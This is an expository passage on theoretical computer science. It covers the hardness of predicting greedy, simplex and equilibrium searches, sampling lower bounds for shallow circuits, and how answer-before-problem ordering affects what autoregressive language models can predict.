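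| Vertex | Role in the circuit | Earlier neighbors | Joins when b = 0 | Joins when b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Added vertex | None | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | Input a | None | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Input b | 0 if b = 0, otherwise none | No | Yes |
| 3 | NOT a | 1 | No | No |
| 4 | NOT b | 2 | Yes | No |
| 5 | a AND b | 3 and 4 | No | Yes |

When b is 0, the algorithm returns the set {0, 1, 4}. The set {0, 1, 5} is also a maximal independent set of the same graph, and a timetabler could use either, but only {0, 1, 4} gives the right value for the circuit.

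Computing a circuit's output from its inputs is the standard P-complete problem, so predicting the greedy algorithm's output is at least as hard as any problem in P. Leslie Valiant had conjectured that the algorithm would be hard to parallelize, and Stephen Cook proved in 1985 that deciding whether a given vertex joins the chosen set is P-complete. Both worked with the complementary version of the problem, in which every two chosen vertices must be neighbors. If TC0 differs from P, no single forward pass can make that decision correctly on every graph.

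Greenlaw and colleagues report that the problem stays P-complete even on graphs that can be drawn without crossing edges and in which no vertex has more than three neighbors. Estimating even roughly how many vertices the algorithm picks is also P-complete. If we attach a million extra vertices to the output vertex of a small circuit and number them last, they all join the set unless the output vertex does, in which case none can. An estimate of the set's size to within a factor of ten would therefore reveal the circuit's output.

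Finding some maximal independent set takes far fewer sequential steps than running a greedy search that considers the vertices one at a time in a fixed order. In an algorithm that Michael Luby published in 1986, every remaining vertex draws a random number in each round. A vertex joins the set if its number is lower than those of all its neighbors, and then the new members and their neighbors leave the graph. About $\log n$ rounds are enough with high probability. *True Work-Efficiency in Parallel Derandomization* (2026) gives an algorithm that needs no randomness, whose number of sequential steps is a power of $\log n$ and whose total number of operations is proportional to the size of the graph. Both algorithms find a valid maximal independent set, but usually not the one the greedy search would find.

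Coloring a graph so that neighbors get different colors follows the same pattern. If no vertex has more than $\Delta$ neighbors, $\Delta + 1$ colors always suffice, and parallel algorithms can find such a coloring quickly. The greedy method takes the vertices in order and gives each one the lowest-numbered color that no earlier neighbor has. Luby showed that predicting the color of a given vertex under this method is P-complete. *Lower Bounds for the Distributed Computation of Degeneracy and k-Core* (November 2026) shows that neither greedy algorithm can be distributed efficiently over a network of computers.

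### Greedy searches with a shortcut

If the graph is a path with its vertices numbered from one end to the other, the algorithm picks vertex 1, skips vertex 2, picks vertex 3, and so on, so it picks the odd-numbered vertices. The decision about vertex 1,000,001 depends on a chain of a million earlier decisions, but the last binary digit of the vertex's number is enough to determine it. In the circuit picture, the path is a row of NOT gates, which cancel in pairs.

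A shortcut exists even if the numbers along the path are jumbled, provided the input lists the vertices in path order. A vertex whose neighbors all have higher numbers always joins. From there, as long as the numbers keep rising, the vertices alternately stay out and join. Where two rising stretches meet, the vertex at the top joins only if both its neighbors stayed out. A shallow circuit can find the start of each stretch by testing all the candidates at once, and then it only has to compute whether each vertex's distance from that start is odd or even.

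Searches on more complicated graphs can also have shortcuts, though deeper ones. *Parallel complexity of lexicographically first problems for tree-structured graphs* shows that finding the greedy independent set is in NC for graphs that resemble trees in a precise sense. Such graphs can encode few of the crossing and branching wires that a general circuit needs.

The obvious way to parallelize the greedy algorithm does not use the shortcut available on the path. *Greedy Sequential Maximal Independent Set and Matching are Parallel on Average* (Blelloch, Fineman and Shun, 2012) studies a version that works in rounds. Each round accepts every remaining vertex that has no earlier neighbor left, then deletes the accepted vertices and their neighbors. This always returns the same set as the sequential algorithm, but on a path numbered in order it accepts only one vertex per round and takes $n/2$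 rounds.

A procedure can be a long chain of steps that each depend on the one before, and its outcome can still be easy to predict. P-completeness is much better evidence against a shortcut than such a chain, because it applies to every method of prediction, including methods unrelated to the procedure.

### Depth-first search and matching

Depth-first search can usually visit the vertices of a graph in many valid orders. In a triangle with corners A, B and C, a search from A may visit B and then C, or C and then B. Programs make such choices by a fixed rule, typically taking the first unvisited neighbor on a list.

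John Reif proved in 1985 that finding the order this rule produces is P-complete. Two years later, Aggarwal and Anderson's *A Random NC Algorithm for Depth First Search* showed how to build some valid depth-first tree in parallel, using random numbers to solve another problem, minimum-weight matching in bipartite graphs. In 2025, Chauhan, Datta and Praveen's *Parallel Complexity of Depth-First-Search and Maximal Path in Restricted Graph Classes* still called a deterministic parallel algorithm for general graphs "an elusive goal".

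In June 2026, *Bipartite Matching is in NC*, by Chatterjee, Ghosh and colleagues, gave a deterministic parallel algorithm for the matching problem. Depth-first search reduces to matching in NC, so finding some depth-first tree is now known to be in NC. Reif's theorem still holds, so predicting the tree that a particular program builds remains P-complete.

A bipartite matching problem might involve $n$ workers, $n$ jobs, and a list of which workers can do which jobs. A perfect matching gives every worker a different job that the worker can do. The textbook algorithms start with a partial assignment and improve it one worker at a time. If Bob can do only the job that Ann has, but Ann could do another, Ann moves and Bob takes her place. Sometimes Ann's new job is taken too, and a long series of workers has to move. Limaye and Husfeldt (2026) explain in *Bipartite Perfect Matching in Deterministic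 NC* that the method looks inherently sequential because the series that will work at one stage depends on all the earlier assignments. The best known parallel algorithm of this type still needs time proportional to $n^{2/3}$.

László Lovász found a completely different approach in 1979. Write the list as a table with a row for each worker and a column for each job, put a 1 where the worker can do the job and a 0 elsewhere, and compute the determinant. Each perfect matching contributes one term. The terms can cancel, though. If two workers can both do both jobs, the determinant is

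$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix} = 1 - 1 = 0$$

even though there are two perfect matchings. Lovász replaced each 1 with a random number, which makes an accidental cancellation unlikely. Determinants are in NC, so this gave a randomized parallel test for whether a perfect matching exists, and other researchers found randomized ways to construct one in the 1980s.

Chatterjee and colleagues add some extra columns to the table, replace the random numbers with fixed blocks of numbers, and test whether the rows of the resulting matrix are linearly independent. If there is no perfect matching, some group of workers can do fewer jobs between them than there are workers in the group, so their rows have too few nonzero columns to be independent. Proving that a perfect matching makes the rows independent is harder, and relies on the fact that polynomials with many separate repeated zeros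 are linearly independent.

Kopparty and Saraf (2026), in *On the CGGRT Criterion for Detecting Bipartite Perfect Matchings in NC*, soon gave a simpler test with a short proof. Their test needs a matrix with about $n^3$ rows, compared with about $n^5$ for the main version of the original. For 100 workers, ignoring constant factors, that is a million rows instead of ten billion. Neither test is likely to replace the textbook method in practice.

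The result is a reason not to infer that a task is serial from the algorithms people usually use for it. It is weaker evidence about the conjecture that NC differs from P, because theorists had long expected a deterministic algorithm, given the randomized ones. The result also doesn't help a transformer with a fixed number of layers. The new algorithm's depth grows as a power of $\log n$, and matching is at least as hard as graph reachability, which itself seems to need more than a fixed number of layers.

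Nor does the theorem reveal which matching a textbook program would return when there are several. If there is only one perfect matching, every correct program must return it, so the parallel algorithm predicts the program's output without moving a single worker. In general, the task of predicting a correct procedure differs from the task of solving the problem only where the problem has more than one valid answer. (Procedures that make mistakes are another matter.)

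### Searches with no limit on their length

All the searches discussed so far finish in a polynomial number of steps, so predicting their outcomes can't be harder than P, because one can run them. Searches that may run for exponentially many steps can be much harder to predict. The relevant class is PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory and no limit on time. It includes all of P and NP, and theorists expect it to be far larger than either.

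A search can run for a long time and still be predictable. A counter that goes from 0 to $2^n - 1$ takes exponentially many steps, but we can state its value after the millionth step without running it. The PSPACE results concern searches whose intermediate states can encode another computation.

One example is local search, which starts with some solution and keeps making small improvements until no small change improves it. Suppose a teacher splits a class into two teams, moving one pupil at a time to put as many pairs of rivals as possible on opposite sides. If every rivalry counts equally, each move increases the number of separated pairs by at least one, so the search ends within a polynomial number of moves. But it can take exponentially many moves when the rivalries have very different weights.

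Johnson, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis introduced the class PLS in the 1980s to describe problems of this kind. A problem in PLS comes with three polynomial-time procedures. The first produces a starting solution, the second scores solutions, and the third finds a better neighboring solution or reports that there is none. Together they define a standard algorithm. *PLS-complete problems with lexicographic cost functions* (2025) notes that finding the local optimum this algorithm reaches is PSPACE-complete for FLIP, a problem in which each solution is a string of bits, a circuit computes its score, and a move changes one bit. Special reductions, called tight reductions, preserve the steps of the search well enough to carry this hardness over to other problems, including the one with the two teams.

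Finding any local optimum for these problems is also hard, probably impossible in polynomial time, so they show only part of the gap in difficulty between solving a problem and predicting a search's outcome. The simplex method shows more of this gap. It solves linear programs, which maximize a quantity such as profit subject to linear limits on materials and labor. The possible plans form a solid with flat sides, and the method moves along its edges from corner to corner until no neighboring corner is better. At each step, George Dantzig's original rule increases the variable with the largest gain per unit.

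Algorithms other than the simplex method can solve linear programs in polynomial time. But Fearnley and Savani (2014) proved in *The Complexity of the Simplex Method* that finding the particular solution the simplex method returns under Dantzig's rule is PSPACE-complete. Specifically, given a linear program, a starting corner and a variable, it is PSPACE-complete to decide whether the variable belongs to the basis (the set of variables that defines a corner) of the optimal solution the method finds. The result holds however the method breaks ties.

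Their proof makes the simplex method run an arbitrary computation by constructing a linear program whose corners encode a clock and two copies of a circuit. At each tick, one copy applies the circuit to its current bits while the other copies the result for the next round, and then they swap roles. The clock ticks exponentially many times, enough to carry out any computation that fits in polynomial memory. The final corner records the answer.

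This theorem requires linear programs with several optimal solutions. If there is only one, any polynomial-time algorithm for linear programming will find it, so the simplex method's final answer is easy to predict. Fearnley and Savani's second theorem concerns the method's steps and doesn't depend on having several optimal solutions. It shows that deciding whether Dantzig's rule will ever bring a given variable into the basis is PSPACE-complete. An imitator that has to reproduce the steps as well as the final answer therefore faces this difficulty even when the optimum is unique. The theorem strengthened a result by Disser and Skutella (2013), who showed in *The Simplex Algorithm is NP-mighty* that the method implicitly solves every problem in NP as it runs.

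The difficulty of prediction depends on the rule as well as the problem. *On Simplex Pivoting Rules and Complexity Theory* (Adler, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein, 2014) considers Dantzig's shadow vertex rule, which gradually turns one objective into another and visits the corners that are best for some mixture of the two. One can predict whether it will visit a given corner by checking whether any mixture makes that corner the best, without following the path. The prediction problem is therefore in P, although the path may be exponentially long.

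Game theory provides a similar contrast. A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by deviating alone. The Lemke-Howson algorithm finds one in a two-player game by following a path through an enormous graph. Each vertex has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so the graph consists of separate lines and loops. The end of any line gives an equilibrium, and the complexity class PPAD captures the difficulty of finding one. The algorithm, however, returns a specific equilibrium, the one at the far end of the line where it starts.

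Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani (2010), in *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions*, proved that finding any of the equilibria the Lemke-Howson algorithm could return, whatever its initial choice, is PSPACE-complete. Checking an answer also becomes harder, because it is easy to verify that a vertex is the end of a line, but nobody knows a short proof that it is the end of the line the search started on. The paper proves the same result for a method that John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed for predicting which of several equilibria people will play. If players settled on an equilibrium in that way, predicting which one they would reach would be harder than finding an equilibrium.

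These PSPACE results all depend on searches that can run for exponentially many steps. Predicting the outcome of a search limited to polynomially many steps is always in P, though it can still be P-complete. For example, one tick of Fearnley and Savani's clock can evaluate an arbitrary circuit.

### Worst cases and typical cases

All these hardness results are about the worst case. Each proof builds special instances that encode a computation, and a school's exam clashes are unlikely to encode one.

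Blelloch and colleagues showed that bad vertex orderings are rare for the greedy independent set, whatever the graph. If the vertices are numbered at random, then with high probability the version that works in rounds finishes within a constant multiple of $\log^2 n$ rounds and returns exactly the same set as the sequential algorithm. Alphabetical order probably has little to do with which exams clash, so the secretary's list may well be easy to compute in parallel.

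The proof divides the random order into batches. A vertex with many undecided neighbors won't stay undecided for long, because it drops out as soon as one of them joins. In a graph with a million vertices, after the first 20,000 are processed, the chance that any vertex still has more than 1,000 undecided neighbors is about 0.2%. Each batch roughly halves the largest number of undecided neighbors that any vertex has, so about $\log n$ batches are enough. Each batch takes about $\log n$ rounds, because a long chain of dependent decisions would require many neighbors to appear one after another in the random order, which is unlikely. In experiments, the method ran 14 to 24 times faster on 32 processors than on one.

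Random graphs are easier still. Calkin, Frieze and Kucera, in *On the Expected Performance of a Parallel Algorithm*, complete an earlier result by showing that the expected number of rounds is proportional to $\log n$ for most edge densities.

The simplex method also takes far fewer steps in practice than the worst case suggests. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained part of this by showing that, with a suitable pivot rule, small random changes to the numbers in a linear program make the expected number of steps polynomial. Such changes can also make the optimal solution unique, and predicting the final answer is then no harder than solving the program.

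However, a problem that is easy to parallelize may still be hard for a fixed number of layers. A bound of $\log^2 n$ rounds rules out the kind of hardness that P-completeness suggests, but the number of rounds may still grow with the graph. The bound also doesn't settle whether a shallow circuit could get most cases right, and worst-case classes are a poor guide to that question. For example, the restricted cup game is well below the P-complete problems in worst-case complexity, but appears hard for shallow circuits on typical inputs too.

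## Can a shallow circuit sample outcomes that it could not compute?

In the cup game, finding where the cups end up after a given list of shuffles seems to be hard for a shallow circuit. But if the circuit can choose the shuffles itself, even one of very small depth can use random bits to write out long random lists of shuffles, each with its correct final arrangement.

### Choosing the answer first

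The simplest example concerns parity, and László Babai and the pair Ravi Boppana and Jeffrey Lagarias published it in 1987. Take $n$ random bits $r_1, \dots, r_n$ and output

$$r_1,\quad r_1 \oplus r_2,\quad r_2 \oplus r_3,\quad \dots,\quad r_{n-1} \oplus r_n,\quad r_n$$

where $\oplus$ (XOR) gives 1 if its two bits differ and 0 if they agree. Call the first $n$ outputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$. If we XOR them all together, every random bit except $r_n$ appears twice and cancels. The last output is therefore the parity of the others. With $n = 3$, the eight possible inputs give these outputs:

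| Random bits $r_1 r_2 r_3$ | String $x_1 x_2 x_3$ | Last output |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 000 | 0 |
| 001 | 001 | 1 |
| 010 | 011 | 0 |
| 011 | 010 | 1 |
| 100 | 110 | 0 |
| 101 | 111 | 1 |
| 110 | 101 | 0 |
| 111 | 100 | 1 |

Each of the eight strings appears once, so the string is uniformly random, and the parity produced with it is always correct. An AC0 circuit that receives the string needs exponentially many gates to compute its parity, but in this construction each output bit depends on at most two random bits, however long the string is.

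The same cancellation works in any finite group. Draw random elements $g_1, \dots, g_n$ and output

$$g_1,\quad g_1^{-1} g_2,\quad g_2^{-1} g_3,\quad \dots,\quad g_{n-1}^{-1} g_n,\quad g_n$$

The product of the first $n$ outputs is $g_n$, because each $g_i$ before the last meets its own inverse. In the cup game, $g_i$ is the arrangement of the cups after $i$ shuffles. The circuit draws all these arrangements at random, and for each neighboring pair it looks up the one shuffle that turns the first into the second. Here is an example with three shuffles of cups A to E:

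| Shuffle | Arrangement afterwards, drawn at random | Moves between places that lead to it |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | A B C D E | |
| 1 | B A D C E | 1 and 2 swap, 3 and 4 swap |
| 2 | C A B D E | 1 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 1 |
| 3 | E B C A D | 1 to 3, 3 to 2, 2 to 4, 4 to 5, 5 to 1 |

A ball under cup A goes from place 1 to place 2, stays there during the second shuffle, and ends in place 4, without anyone having to follow it.

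The samples are perfect if the circuit receives random arrangements as its input. If it receives coin tosses instead, they are slightly imperfect, because six tosses give 64 equally likely values and the restricted game has only 60 arrangements. The circuit can make ten attempts in parallel and use the first value that falls among the first 60. All ten attempts fail about once in a trillion times. A shallow circuit can therefore sample the restricted game almost perfectly, although it can apparently only guess the answer to a long random list that someone else supplies.

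AC0 circuits cannot count the ones in a long string, but they can sample random strings together with the count. Viola (2010), in *The complexity of distributions*, gives circuits whose distance from the exact distribution is $2^{-n}$. These circuits choose the count first, with the right probabilities, then write that many ones followed by zeros, and finally shuffle the string with a random permutation, which AC0 circuits can sample almost uniformly. Filmus, Leigh and colleagues (2022) note in *Sampling and Certifying Symmetric Functions* that AC0 can therefore sample a random string together with any property that depends only on its number of ones, including majority.

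The same is true of some problems with many valid answers. In the Parity Halving Problem, the input is a string with an even number of ones, and the task is to write a second string whose parity matches that of half that number. *Quantum Advantage from Sampling Shallow Circuits* (2025) points out that AC0 circuits can't solve this problem but can exactly sample a related distribution of input-output pairs.

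The approach even works for the secretary's greedy search, at least when the clashes are random. Suppose a separate coin toss determines whether each pair of exams clashes. An exam joins the list if it clashes with none of the $k$ exams already on it, which has probability $2^{-k}$. The number of exams until the next one joins therefore depends only on $k$ and fresh randomness. A circuit can draw all these gaps at once and add them up with majority gates, which gives the positions of the chosen exams before any clashes are drawn. It then fills in the clashes so that no two chosen exams clash and each rejected exam clashes with at least one exam chosen before it. A coin toss determines every other pair.

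This produces a random timetabling problem together with the secretary's answer, and we can make the frequencies as close to the true ones as we like. But predicting the secretary's choice for a given timetable is P-complete in the worst case.

### Catching a sampler that reads few bits

These examples make it hard to find distributions that a weak circuit can't sample. Viola proposed searching for them systematically, and challenged researchers to find an explicit yes-or-no function $b$ such that no small AC0 circuit can sample pairs $(X, b(X))$ with $X$ uniformly random. The usual hard functions, such as parity and majority, did not meet the challenge.

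Viola's first results concern local samplers, in which each output bit depends on at most $d$ random input bits. One target distribution is a random $n$-bit string with exactly $n/2$ ones. To prove that local samplers do not produce this distribution, Viola constructs a test that their outputs usually pass and true samples almost never pass.

Two extreme cases are easy to test for. If the sampler always writes the same string, the test checks for that string. If it tosses a fair coin for each output, the test counts the ones, because 100 tosses give exactly 50 ones only 8% of the time.

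For samplers in between, the proof selects many random bits, no two of which affect the same output, and fixes the rest. The outputs that depend on one selected bit form a short block. Each block can now take at most two values, independently of the other blocks. If many blocks have only one possible value, the sampler can produce so few strings that a true sample is unlikely to be among them.

Even if most blocks can change, the total number of ones might not vary, because a block can switch between 01 and 10, as some do in the parity construction. The test therefore also counts the blocks that contain only zeros. The blocks are short, so a true sample has many of these, and the test detects a sampler that can't produce many. If the sampler can produce many, then most of those blocks switch between no ones and at least one. By a theorem of Littlewood and Offord from the 1940s, the sum of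 $t$ independent quantities, each with two equally likely values, equals any particular number with probability at most proportional to $1/\sqrt{t}$. The sampler will therefore usually get the total wrong.

The resulting distance is at least $1 - 1/n^{0.49}$ if $d$ is at most a small multiple of $\log n$ and the sampler uses few more random bits than it needs. *Locality Bounds for Sampling Hamming Slices* (Kane, Ostuni and Wu, 2024) proves a distance of $1 - O(1/\sqrt{n})$ for constant $d$ without the limit on random bits. No better bound is possible, since independent fair coins come that close.

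A year later the same three researchers worked out which symmetric distributions local samplers can approximate. A distribution is symmetric if all strings with the same number of ones are equally likely. Kane, Ostuni and Wu (2025), in *Symmetric Distributions from Shallow Circuits*, proved that a local sampler close to such a distribution must be close to a mixture of a few simple ones: random strings of even parity, random strings of odd parity, and strings of independent bits that are each 1 with a probability that is a multiple of $2^{-d}$. The parity construction is therefore nearly the only surprise of its kind. (The circuits in the paper's title are local, which makes them much weaker than AC0.)

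### Codes, permutations and biased coins

The standard hard target for AC0 is a good error-correcting code, a large set of strings, called codewords, any two of which differ in a constant fraction of positions. Lovett and Viola proved in 2011 that the statistical distance between the uniform distribution over codewords and the output distribution of any small AC0 circuit approaches 1 at a polynomial rate. Beck, Impagliazzo and Lovett strengthened this result in *Large Deviation Bounds for Decision Trees and Sampling Lower Bounds for AC0-circuits*. Codes are hard to sample, roughly, because changing one random input bit usually changes few of an AC0 circuit's output bits, while any two codewords differ in many.

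Viola's challenge was about sampling a random string with a one-bit label, so codes didn't meet it. A sampler can always output a random string and guess the label, which puts it at distance exactly 1/2 from the target. Viola met the challenge in *Sampling Lower Bounds* (2020) with an explicit function for which small AC0 circuits can do almost no better than this, since their distance is always at least 1/2 minus an exponentially small amount.

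Permutations are hard for a different kind of sampler. *Sampling Permutations with Cell Probes is Hard* (Alekseev, Göös and colleagues, 2025) considers a sampler that has a memory whose cells contain random numbers from 1 to $n$. It computes each output by reading $d$ cells one after another, and can use what it finds in one cell to choose the next. The paper proves that with $d$ up to $(\log n)^{1/2-\varepsilon}$, for any constant $\varepsilon > 0$, the distance between the sampler's output distribution and that of a random ordering of $n$ items is exponentially close to 1. About $(\log n)^2$ reads per output are enough. If the sampler must choose the cells for each output in advance, even $n^{0.001}$ reads per output are too few.

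The argument has two cases. If the outputs contain little randomness, they cover only a tiny fraction of the $n!$ orderings. If they contain a lot, many outputs are nearly independent, so two of them will probably be the same number, which never happens in a permutation. The obstacle is the limit on how many cells each output may read, and it has little to do with depth, since AC0 circuits sample permutations easily.

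Two papers from 2026 allow each output to read every random bit but restrict how it combines them. Each output is a polynomial of degree $d$, meaning the parity of several products of at most $d$ random bits each. The target is a string of $n$ independent bits, each equal to 1 with probability 1/3. *On Sampling Lower Bounds for Polynomials* (Khodabandeh and Shinkar, 2026) proves that for every constant degree, the distance between the output distribution and the target distribution tends to 1 as $n$ grows.

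The hardest step is to show that a single output's probability of being 1 stays at least a fixed distance from 1/3, however many random bits the output reads. This is obvious for local samplers, because an output that reads $d$ fair coins has a probability that is a multiple of $2^{-d}$. Polynomials can come closer to 1/3, and Khodabandeh and Shinkar describe one of degree 3 that equals 1 with probability 43/128, which differs from 1/3 by only 1/384.

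Their bounds weaken quickly as the degree grows. The overlap of two distributions is 1 minus their distance. For degree 3, they bound the overlap by $2^{-c\sqrt{\log\log n}}$ for some constant $c$, where $n$ is the number of outputs, and $\sqrt{\log\log n}$ is only about 2 when $n$ is a million. *Exponential Sampling Lower Bounds for Polynomial Sources* (Zhong, September 2026) improved the bound to $e^{-c_d n}$ for every constant degree $d$. No bound can shrink faster than exponentially in $n$, because a sampler that always outputs zeros has an overlap of $(2/3)^n$. But $c_2$ is $2^{-26}$, so the bound for degree 2 stays close to 1 until there are tens of millions of outputs.

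### No known limits for TC0

None of these bounds applies to TC0, the class that contains transformers. A TC0 circuit can produce every hard target in the table, up to a tiny error.

| Sampler | Target it can't produce | How a TC0 circuit produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Local | Strings with exactly half ones | Shuffle $n/2$ ones and $n/2$ zeros |
| AC0 | Codewords of a good linear code | Compute each bit as a parity of random message bits |
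| Cell probes | Random permutations | Give each item a long random number and sort |
| Low-degree polynomials | Bits that are 1 with probability 1/3 | Compare a long random binary fraction with 1/3 |

Nobody has found an explicit distribution that TC0 circuits provably can't sample, apart from trivial cases such as an event with probability exactly 1/3, which no finite number of fair coin flips can produce. *Hard-to-Sample Distributions from Robust Extractors* (Byramji, Kane and colleagues, April 2026) lists the same problem as open for AC0 circuits with added parity gates, all of which TC0 contains, even for much weaker distance bounds. Hard distributions do exist, since there are far more distributions than small circuits, but that argument doesn't identify one.

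Zhong constructs hard targets for polynomials of degree up to about a third of $\log_2 n$, with a different target for each degree. This is partial progress towards handling AC0 with parity gates by the route that Byramji and colleagues suggest, which would require degrees up to any fixed power of $\log n$.

Sampling lower bounds for TC0 face a more basic obstacle. Proving that TC0 can't sample a distribution that some polynomial-time program can sample would also prove that TC0 differs from P, which nobody knows how to do. The program's output is a polynomial-time function of its random bits, so if TC0 equaled P, a shallow circuit could compute that function and sample the distribution.

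Assuming that the classes differ isn't enough to prove a lower bound on sampling either. Even if TC0 circuits cannot compute the cup game, a far weaker circuit can sample its instances with their answers. As Zhong notes, a sampler may generate the instance and the answer together without evaluating the function, so a lower bound must rule out every way of doing this.

The method that Byramji and colleagues develop runs into the same obstacle. The method uses an extractor, a function that returns a nearly fair bit on every sufficiently random source of a certain type. Suppose a sampler produces random strings $X$ labeled with the extractor's value. A second sampler can then write $X$ if the label is 1 and a fresh random string otherwise. The extractor returns 1 on the second sampler's output with probability $1/2 + 1/2 \cdot 1/2 = 3/4$. But the second sampler is only slightly more complex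 than the first, so the extractor should return 1 on its output about half the time. This contradiction shows that the first sampler can't exist.

This argument rules out perfect samplers and those with exponentially small error. A sampler with a larger error could put, for example, 1% of its probability on a single string, and the extractor's guarantee would no longer apply. Byramji and colleagues therefore require extractors that tolerate a few overly likely strings. This gives a distance of nearly 1/4 for one labeled string and nearly 1 for many independent ones.

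To use the method against TC0, we would need an extractor for sources that TC0 circuits produce, and no TC0 circuit could compute it. If one could, a TC0 sampler could draw ten random strings and output the first one on which the extractor returns 1. This output would be almost as random as a fair source, yet the extractor would return 1 on it more than 99.8% of the time instead of about half the time. Constructing the extractor would therefore prove that an explicit function lies outside TC0.

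None of the hard targets resembles the outcomes of a realistic search. They are codewords, permutations, biased coins and specially constructed functions, which researchers chose because the proofs work for them. No theorem settles whether a shallow circuit could produce chess positions together with the moves of an engine that has little time to search, in the right proportions. For a single position known in advance, the task is trivial, because the circuit's designer can build in the engine's move frequencies. The difficulty is finding those frequencies for a position supplied as input.

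## Does it matter whether the problem comes before the answer?

Developers train a language model to predict each token of an existing text from the tokens before it. If the text states a problem before its answer, the model has to sample an answer to a problem that somebody else chose, so it can't choose the answer first. If the answer comes before the problem, the task may be much easier.

Large prime numbers are the standard example. A model only has to multiply if a text gives two primes before their product, but it has to factor if the product comes first. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, consider sentences stating that the prime factors of $m$ are $p_1 \times p_2$, where both primes are long and random. A program can write such sentences with exactly the right frequencies by picking the primes, multiplying them and filling in the blanks.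 A model that writes from left to right has to produce $m$ before the factors. Cao and Vempala conclude that, if factoring is hard and the numbers are long enough, the output distribution of any efficient left-to-right model is at total variation distance at least 0.99 from the true one.

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, gives a similar example with hashes. A hash function turns a text, such as a password, into a string that looks random. Anyone can write down a password followed by its hash. If the hash comes first, predicting the password means reversing the hash function, although the person who wrote the list did nothing difficult. (Weak passwords are an exception, because a predictor can hash a million common ones and look for a match.)

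### One-way functions

Cryptographers call a function $f$ one-way if an efficient program can compute $f(x)$, but any efficient program given $f(x)$ for a random $x$ has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces that output. Any such input counts, so a function that always returns 0 is not one-way, even though nobody could tell which $x$ went in. Most cryptography relies on one-way functions, but nobody has proved that they exist, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP.

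Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, calculate how much the harder order increases log loss. If one-way functions exist, so do pseudorandom generators, which stretch a random seed of $n$ bits into, say, $2n$ bits that no efficient program can distinguish from coin tosses. Suppose a text consists of the generator's output followed by the seed. The seed determines the whole text, so the lowest possible average log loss is $n$ bits. An efficient model can't predict the output appreciably better than it could predict coin tosses, so its loss is nearly $2n$ bits before it reaches the seed. Mazor and colleagues prove that, for every constant $\varepsilon > 0$, an efficient model's loss exceeds the minimum by at least $(1-\varepsilon)n$ bits once $n$ is large. If the seed comes first, an efficient model can reach the minimum by assigning probability 1/2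 to each possible value of each seed bit and then computing the output.

The proof shows how a model that beat the bound could be used to break the generator. Such a model would often give the generator's outputs a much higher probability than $2^{-2n}$. It couldn't do so for many random strings, because its probabilities sum to 1. A program could therefore distinguish the generator's outputs from random strings by checking how much probability the model gives each string.

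Mazor and colleagues also derive a converse from a 1989 theorem by Russell Impagliazzo and Michael Luby. If one-way functions don't exist, even in a slightly weaker form, then every distribution that an efficient program can sample has an efficient next-token model that approximates it closely, whatever the order of the text.

Cao and Vempala's main theorem concerns recurrent networks, which update a memory as they read and can run for many steps per token. Under the theorem, minimizing the next-token loss over networks of a suitable size produces a model whose output no small network can distinguish from the training text by examining $k$ tokens at a time. A small network can multiply two factors and compare the result with $m$, so the trained model would have to factor $m$. This doesn't contradict their factoring example, because the theorem keeps the model's size polynomial in $k$ but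 allows its running time to be exponential, which is enough to try every possible factor.

### Randomness that the text doesn't record

Neither deep nor shallow networks can feasibly invert one-way functions. The cup game is hard specifically for shallow networks, and changing the order of the text doesn't remove that difficulty.

Suppose a text lists $n$ random shuffles $x_1, \dots, x_n$ of the restricted game and then their combined effect $y$. A shallow circuit can write the whole text by first drawing the arrangements at random, which don't appear in the text, and then working out each shuffle from the arrangements immediately before and after it.

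An autoregressive model, which writes token by token, can't use this method. After the model writes two shuffles, the next forward pass receives only those shuffles, not the current arrangement. Any random numbers used to select those tokens are no longer available. To recover the arrangement, the model has to combine all the shuffles so far, which is the same problem as the cup game. Real models store numbers from earlier positions to avoid recomputing them, but those numbers depend only on the tokens, and computing them takes no more depth than a single pass.

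For most of the text, the missing arrangements don't matter, because each new shuffle is uniformly random whatever came before. The difficulty comes at the end. Any $n$ of the $n+1$ tokens are independent of one another, and together they determine the remaining one. If $y$ comes last, the model has to compute $x_1 x_2 \cdots x_n$. If $y$ comes first and some shuffle $x_k$ comes last, the model has to compute

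$$x_k = (x_1 \cdots x_{k-1})^{-1}\; y\; (x_{k+1} \cdots x_n)^{-1}$$

Whatever order the tokens come in, the last one is a product of all the others, some of them inverted. A shallow model that always predicted the last token correctly could solve the cup game, so no such model exists if TC0 and NC1 differ.

For parity, the argument doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture. In a text made of random bits and their parity, the last bit is always the parity of the others, whatever order the bits are in. A transformer whose precision limits it to AC0 can't compute that bit reliably on long texts, although a far weaker circuit can generate the whole text.

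### Easy to check, hard to continue

Some texts are hard to continue even for models with far more depth than a transformer. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, study strings that consist of a logical formula followed by true-or-false values that satisfy it. One of their examples is

$$(A_1 \lor \lnot A_2 \lor A_3) \land (A_1 \lor \lnot A_4)$$

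where $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and", and $\lnot$ means "not". Of the 16 possible assignments, 11 satisfy the formula, and $A_1$ is true in 8 of them. If all satisfying assignments are equally likely, the first token after the formula should be "true" with probability 8/11.

Checking whether a given assignment satisfies a formula is quick. But a model that gives the right next-token probabilities can be used to decide whether a formula $F$ has any satisfying assignment, which is an NP-complete problem. Add a new first variable $A_0$ and write the formula $\lnot A_0 \lor F$. Setting $A_0$ to false always satisfies this formula, so the text always has a valid continuation. Setting $A_0$ to true works only if $F$ can be satisfied, so the probability that the first value is "true" is above zero exactly when $F$ has a solution.

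The theorem covers every model whose running time and parameter count grow at most polynomially with the length of the text, however much data and computation went into training. If such a model gave the right probabilities, every problem in NP would have polynomial-size circuits, which most theorists don't expect. Assuming that some NP problems don't have such circuits, Lin and colleagues also prove that these models can't get every probability right to within a constant factor. This holds for a variant in which every string has a positive probability, so the difficulty doesn't come from softmax's inability to return zero.

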